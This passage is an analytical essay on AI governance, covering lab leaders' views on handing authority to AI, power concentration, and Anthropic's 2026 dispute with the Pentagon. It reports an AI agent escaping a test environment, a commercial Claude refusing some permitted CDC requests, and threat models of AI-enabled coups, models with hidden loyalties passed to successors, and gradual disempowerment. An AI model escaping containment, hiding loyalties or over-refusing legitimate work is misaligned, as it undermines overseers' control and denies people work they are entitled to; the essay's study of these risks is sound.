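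Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI has at least shown some willingness to delay its own work out of caution. It says that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent escaped a test environment. But even a well-enforced cap would mainly address loss of control, and a company could still use a model at the limit to dominate others.

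### Hassabis, Suleyman, Wang and Musk

Demis Hassabis, whose company built the Habermas Machine, has focused on international institutions. In 2025 interviews, he proposed a joint AGI research center modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with a body to monitor unsafe projects and something like a technical United Nations to oversee how countries use the systems. These institutions would give governments far more control over development than Altman's plan for personal AGI would by itself.

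Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, argues in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, that cheap, powerful technology strengthens both giant companies and small violent groups. He expects weakened governments to struggle with either, and says they risk catastrophe if they leave the technology open and a surveillance state if they clamp down. Altman's "narrow middle path" is close to this argument. Suleyman has since called for "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays within set limits and works for people.

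Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written mainly about rivalry between states. He co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They expect countries to deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it. A coalition that followed Amodei's entente strategy would be an obvious target for such sabotage.

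Elon Musk has had more direct influence on government than any other lab leader. In 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, a US effort to cut federal spending and staff. One of its engineers built an AI tool to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel, but it badly misread the value of some. Musk also expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", though he has backed technology that would connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. The remark comes close to approving of an AI takeover, rather than only predicting one.

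### The dispute of November 2026

A handover would give AI systems the final authority over decisions that people or their elected governments now make. Some people in AI think this would be a good outcome. Teslo met an employee of a large lab who saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought a handover much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive. He would rather let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people had built one and satisfied themselves that it fully shared their values. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. This is a hard question because a handover might leave nobody able to correct a mistake.

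Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, says people in the AI industry share a "silent consensus" that a handover to AI is inevitable, whether or not they like it. They expect AI to surpass people, become better at running companies and governments, and so end up running them. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from a lecture Ball gave at Harvard in October and carries a note that the views are not necessarily OpenAI's. In the lecture, Ball argued that believers in the consensus keep overestimating the speed of change. Ball said that if they had been told five or ten years ago what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

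This is decent evidence that institutions change slowly, but weak evidence of where they will end up. Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go. Each company could then give its AI more authority to keep up with the others, leading to a handover that nobody wanted.

On November 25 Axios reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. These employees reportedly drew an analogy with self-driving cars, reasoning that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing to let it take over becomes irrational or even unethical. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic responded that Amodei has often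 argued publicly for human control of AI, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Mills also quoted Amodei himself, but the quotes are weaker evidence than they first appear. In a February interview with *The New York Times*, Amodei said that where lives and safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That covers a lot, but he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. His 2024 remark that AI systems would be "ordering humans" around was about who would direct scientific research. He told CBS that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. That remark is the most troubling for democracy because it concerns the state's power to kill, but it is conditional and doesn't say that AI should choose when to go to war.

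The passage on money comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei imagines an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, using judgment ultimately derived from human values. He offers this as one of several speculations, all of which he says have "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation. Mills calls it one possible future but leaves out the warning. Such an economy would still hand AI some of the most important decisions a society makes, even if people kept electing their governments.

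Mills also cited a slide, surfaced in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided faster, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called AI governance "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.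 He had a "mixed" view of those tasks. He would slow or stop some uses to limit job losses, and he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its successors fully autonomously.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address the remarks Mills had quoted. He also didn't say how much of the work on Claude's successors Claude could safely do. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September. Axios stood by its report, and Amodei's account of his own views doesn't show that the report was wrong about his staff. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has also disavowed a handover.

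Other lab leaders had already taken positions on handing decisions to AI. On November 22, after an Anthropic breakthrough on a major mathematics problem, Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch", and at a *New York Times* conference he called a gradual handover "a terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans.

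Amodei has a point about the products, since OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki expect AI to do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Amodei and Altman now hardly differ on principle. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with his public record, but argues that the only workable alternative any lab has to a handover is not building superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the project at all. The quoted remarks show that Amodei would let AI make some very important decisions, but not that he wants it to govern, so it matters a lot whether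 his distinction holds.

### When completing a task becomes governing

The distinction is clear at the extremes. An AI that designs a drug isn't governing anyone, but one that sets tax rates is. A claim for disability benefit falls in between. Suppose an AI gathers the medical records, ranks the options (approve, refuse or ask for more evidence) and drafts a decision with reasons, and an official signs it. Formally, the AI has completed a task and the official has made the decision, but if the official signs every draft regardless of what it says, the AI is deciding whether the claimant gets the benefit.

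In some cases, European law already treats a decision as automated even if a person signs off on it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving Schufa, a German company that produces credit scores. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a loan.

Counting how often officials overturn the AI's drafts wouldn't show who decides, because a rate near zero could mean either that officials never read the drafts or that the drafts are nearly always right. The agency could find out with an experiment. It would take 200 borderline practice claims, prepare an approving and a refusing draft for each, and give each official one of the two at random. If officials approved 55% of the claims with an approving draft and 50% of those with a refusing draft, they would be making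 up their own minds. If the figures were 95% and 10%, the drafts would be determining the outcomes. The agency could also plant obvious errors, such as a draft that leaves out the evidence in a doctor's letter, and count how many the officials caught.

Officials can catch such an error only if they see the letter. The AI chooses which facts go into its summary, so officials need the full file, the chance to speak to the claimant and enough time. An official who has to sign 60 decisions in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. Officials also need to be free to disagree with the AI, because signing is safer for them if managers question every draft they overturn and none that they sign.

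An official could accept nearly every decision the AI drafts and still leave the public in charge, provided that elected legislators wrote the rules, outsiders can check the results and claimants can appeal to a person who looks at the facts again. This works well when the rule is an income limit, which the AI only has to apply correctly. It works less well when the law requires a "reasonable" excuse for turning down a job, because the AI then partly decides what the law means, and does so in thousands of cases at once.

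The agency also has to be able to manage without the AI. The legal right to overrule the system is worth little once experienced staff have left and nobody remembers how to assess a claim. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this can happen to a whole society, because AI that replaces human work and thought can also weaken voting and the other controls people have over their institutions. Altman described something similar at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he feared that people would come to depend on AI they couldn't understand, and that society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without malice from anyone. In that future, agencies automate one task after another, each for a good reason, without anyone deciding to let AI govern. A rule applied to each task separately could allow them all.

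## The objection that AI concentrates power, and the replies

Nobody can rule a country alone. A president who wants to jail opponents needs police officers to arrest them, guards to hold them and judges willing to allow it, and any of these people may refuse. If AI systems did this work instead, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate. This is the main reason to fear that AI will concentrate power, and it applies to elected governments and companies as well as dictatorships.

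### What human refusal is worth

Suppose each person who receives an illegal order has an independent 10% chance of refusing it, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. An order that needs five people then has about a 59% chance of being carried out (0.9^5), while one that needs 100 people has about a 0.003% chance (0.9^100). A ruler who replaced 95 of those 100 people with obedient machines would raise the chance of success from about 0.003% to about 59%.

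One refusal may not stop an order, because the ruler can find someone else. If the order fails only when at least 20 of the 100 people refuse, it succeeds about 99.8% of the time. People also watch one another, so they may obey or refuse together. If all 100 obey nine times out of ten and all refuse the tenth time, each person still has a 10% chance of refusing, but the ruler succeeds 90% of the time, the same as if the order needed only one person.

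The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Soldiers who refuse orders often fail to stop a coup, but a few refusals can change everyone's guess and end it suddenly. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

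Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so a police force of a million copies would mostly obey together or refuse together. In principle, this could make AI a better check on power grabs than people are. Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution that Claude should think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and should refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. But whoever controls the training can remove the refusal from every copy at once, which no general can do to an army. Refusal would matter most in models built for military or intelligence work, but when Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, it said that the document covered its general-access models and that some specialized models did not fully fit it.

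### Amodei's four tools and four kinds of actor

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei lists four tools that could create or entrench an autocracy. One is a swarm of millions of armed drones, which could defeat other armies and follow every citizen. Two more are surveillance and propaganda, which AI could tailor to each person. The last is strategic advice from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the chancellor who unified Germany.

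Amodei then ranks the actors who might misuse these tools. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines strong AI, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. Democracies that compete in AI come second. Undemocratic countries with large datacenters come third, since their governments could seize the computers and run someone else's models on them. AI companies come last, which he admits is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. They have datacenters, expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users. He thinks they are less dangerous because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal or look very suspicious.

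He argues that democracies should use AI for national defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people "entirely illegitimate". He accepts that autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI have proper uses in defense, but asks for great caution and strong guardrails. His main fear about drones is that, with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons directly.

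Amodei also explains why existing law may not be enough. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Until now there was little point, because nobody could have listened to all the recordings. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million. AI could transcribe everything and work out the loyalties of most citizens at a small fraction of what the Stasi cost. Surveillance on this scale used to be too expensive, so the law never had to forbid it. He therefore favors new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment.

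The rule is sensible but hard to enforce, because it restricts only how a government uses a tool, and drones that guard a border can be redeployed to patrol the capital. Amodei also wants democracies to be predominant in AI, which makes this problem worse. The more his entente strategy succeeds, the fewer outsiders could resist a coalition member that turned on its own people.

### Seizing power and losing it gradually

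Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to a deliberate takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson discusses in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to the leader. Someone could build an AI system that appears to serve the government but is secretly loyal to one person. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade and design weapons better than everyone else combined.

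Secret loyalties are the best reason to doubt that AI companies belong at the bottom of Amodei's list. A company wouldn't need its own army if a country's army ran on models secretly loyal to the company. If AI systems build their successors, a hidden loyalty might also pass from one generation to the next, and fewer and fewer people would be able to notice. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, outside auditors to search for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems.

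Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI could concentrate power even if nobody tried to seize it. In its account, states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that ignored its citizens would risk strikes, falling revenue and a weak army. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply over four-fifths of federal revenue. If AI did most of the work, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, and the government would have more reason to please them than to please voters. Companies could use their wealth to influence laws and the media, which would make it harder for voters to reverse the trend.

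Countries that depend on oil give some idea of what this might be like. Many of their governments can pay for police and handouts without taxing ordinary people much, and many are autocratic. Norway, an exception, was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they are in place before the government becomes financially independent of its citizens. But Norway still needed its people to work and serve in the army, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state no longer needed them for either.

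The safeguards against coups would do little to stop gradual disempowerment. An auditor can check a model for secret loyalties, and a model can refuse to help overthrow a government, but nobody in Kulveit and colleagues' account has to break a law. People would have to protect their influence in other ways, such as sharing ownership of AI widely or letting humans make some decisions even where AI makes them better. Coups are the more urgent danger because a small group could act within days, but gradual disempowerment may be harder to prevent because each step would be legal and most would be popular.

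### The objection that nobody asked the public

Some critics object to how AI companies got their power. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would first ask whether to build machines that can replace human workers, whereas companies ask how people would like to adjust them. The companies also choose whether to follow the answers, as in Anthropic's exercise with about 1,000 Americans, so he considers such consultation little more than market research. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who invented nuclear weapons and was merely open to the idea that governments might have a say in their use.

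Lovely also quotes Amodei's February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Amodei suggested that representative governments could have input into Claude's constitution, but said he wouldn't do this today "because the legislative process is so slow". This is a poor excuse, because a company can consult a legislature's committee, or publish a draft and answer objections to it, without waiting for a law.

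One could reply that societies almost never vote on inventions. Nobody held a referendum on the car or the internet, and elected legislatures could have banned the development of AGI but have not. Lovely is also guessing when he says the public would vote against it. But lawmakers could regulate cars after seeing what cars did. Amodei's own predictions strengthen the case for asking the public first, because he thinks AI could escape human control or make an autocracy permanent, and lawmakers might then have no later chance to regulate it.

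Computer scientist Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres make a related argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They trace the goal of building AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that they link to the history of eugenics. In their view, companies use talk of safety and benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while centralizing power. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks that others can test properly. The origins of an idea don't show whether it is right, but their practical point is sound. Outsiders can check whether a system that reads X-rays works, but "benefiting humanity" is too vague a goal to test.

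James O'Sullivan, a scholar of digital culture at University College Cork, is more concerned with the word "inevitable". In *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that once people accept that superintelligence is coming, they stop asking whether anyone should build it, and a small group of technologists gets to decide the future. Amodei's claim that stopping AI is "fundamentally untenable" invites suspicion because it suits a company that wants to continue. The claim could still be true, because rival countries might carry on, so Amodei and his critics both need to answer each other's arguments.

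### Limits on companies and oversight by governments

Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be adequate for AI companies. He suggests they could publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their products to manipulate public opinion in their own favor. The promise about computing power is the most useful, because it would make it harder for one executive to use thousands of copies of a model for a private plan. But a promise only helps if outsiders can tell when a company breaks it, so this one would need something like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposed in September.

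In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported in California, New York and Illinois were no longer enough. Those laws require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He compared the most advanced models to airplanes, which American regulators can ground. Under his proposal, developers would have to submit their models to testing and auditing, and the authorities could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. At the end of November he published five principles for legislation, which added his speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

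Such laws would transfer some real power from companies to the public, though they address some dangers better than others. Blocking a release protects people from a model that helps terrorists make weapons, but it does not by itself stop a company from using an unreleased model internally, which is what Davidson and his colleagues worry about. A limit on recursive self-improvement would restrict what companies do internally, as would OpenAI's proposed capability limits. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would give its proposals "substantial financial backing". A company that pays to promote rules for itself is using its wealth to influence the law, even if the rules are good.

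Amodei raised the idea that most directly answers Lovely in a CBS interview in September. When asked whether he would give up the technology to the government, he said he would to "the right combination of governments". He then backed away from "handing over" and spoke of oversight or joint governance by several elected governments. He worried that a single government could abuse AI just as easily as a single company could. Lovely points out that Amodei called this "the work of years" but also thinks powerful AI could arrive within about a year.

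Joint oversight would at least prevent any single leader from misusing the technology unnoticed. But the US government, which has jurisdiction over Anthropic and its main American rivals, would have to agree to share control with other governments, and its dealings with Anthropic in 2026 suggest that it would not.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on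 mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused, and gave a different kind of reason for each restriction. He wrote that today's AI is not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without people, though fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He objected to surveillance on principle. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Any manufacturer might make the first objection, which is about what its product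 can do, but the second is a political judgment that some legal uses are incompatible with democracy.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defense contractors could not do any business with the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department canceled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

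In August Rita Lin, a judge in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair process. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security a few days before declaring it a danger. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier.

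In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation made under the other statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect but did not cancel the designation that the appeals court upheld.

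On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reported that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on the company.

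The government argues that decisions about military operations belong to the elected president, not to Amodei, whom nobody elected. Common Dreams quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that no company may dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Parnell also said the military had no interest in either of the disputed uses. If so, accepting the restrictions would have made little difference to its operations. But the boundaries could be unclear in practice. A ship under attack by dozens of drones might need a system that fires before anyone can approve each shot, and its captain would not want to check first whether a contract allowed it. The government could also point out that in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from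 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

Anthropic agrees that private companies have no role in operational decisions and says its exceptions concern only broad areas of use. Lin found that the restrictions on the department's work were purely contractual and that Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude, so the company had no technical means of enforcing them. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the Pentagon already had contracts with Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. A refusal to sell under those conditions is much weaker than a veto. It would be closer to one if Anthropic's models were so far ahead that the military couldn't do without them.

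Anthropic told the appeals court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. This is its best argument. If AI makes officials and soldiers easier to replace, some of their power to refuse passes to the companies that supply the AI. A government that can cripple a company for refusing has then largely removed that check too. Refusals can still spread, as they do among soldiers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic even though their employers stood to gain its contracts.

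Constitutional protections still should not depend on a company's conscience, because its next chief executive may have different views and a rival may have no scruples about the matter. Amodei, a company executive, and Hegseth, an executive-branch official, were arguing over limits that Congress had never set. If Congress banned AI-driven mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would bind every supplier and every administration, and the two men would not have to settle the question in a contract.
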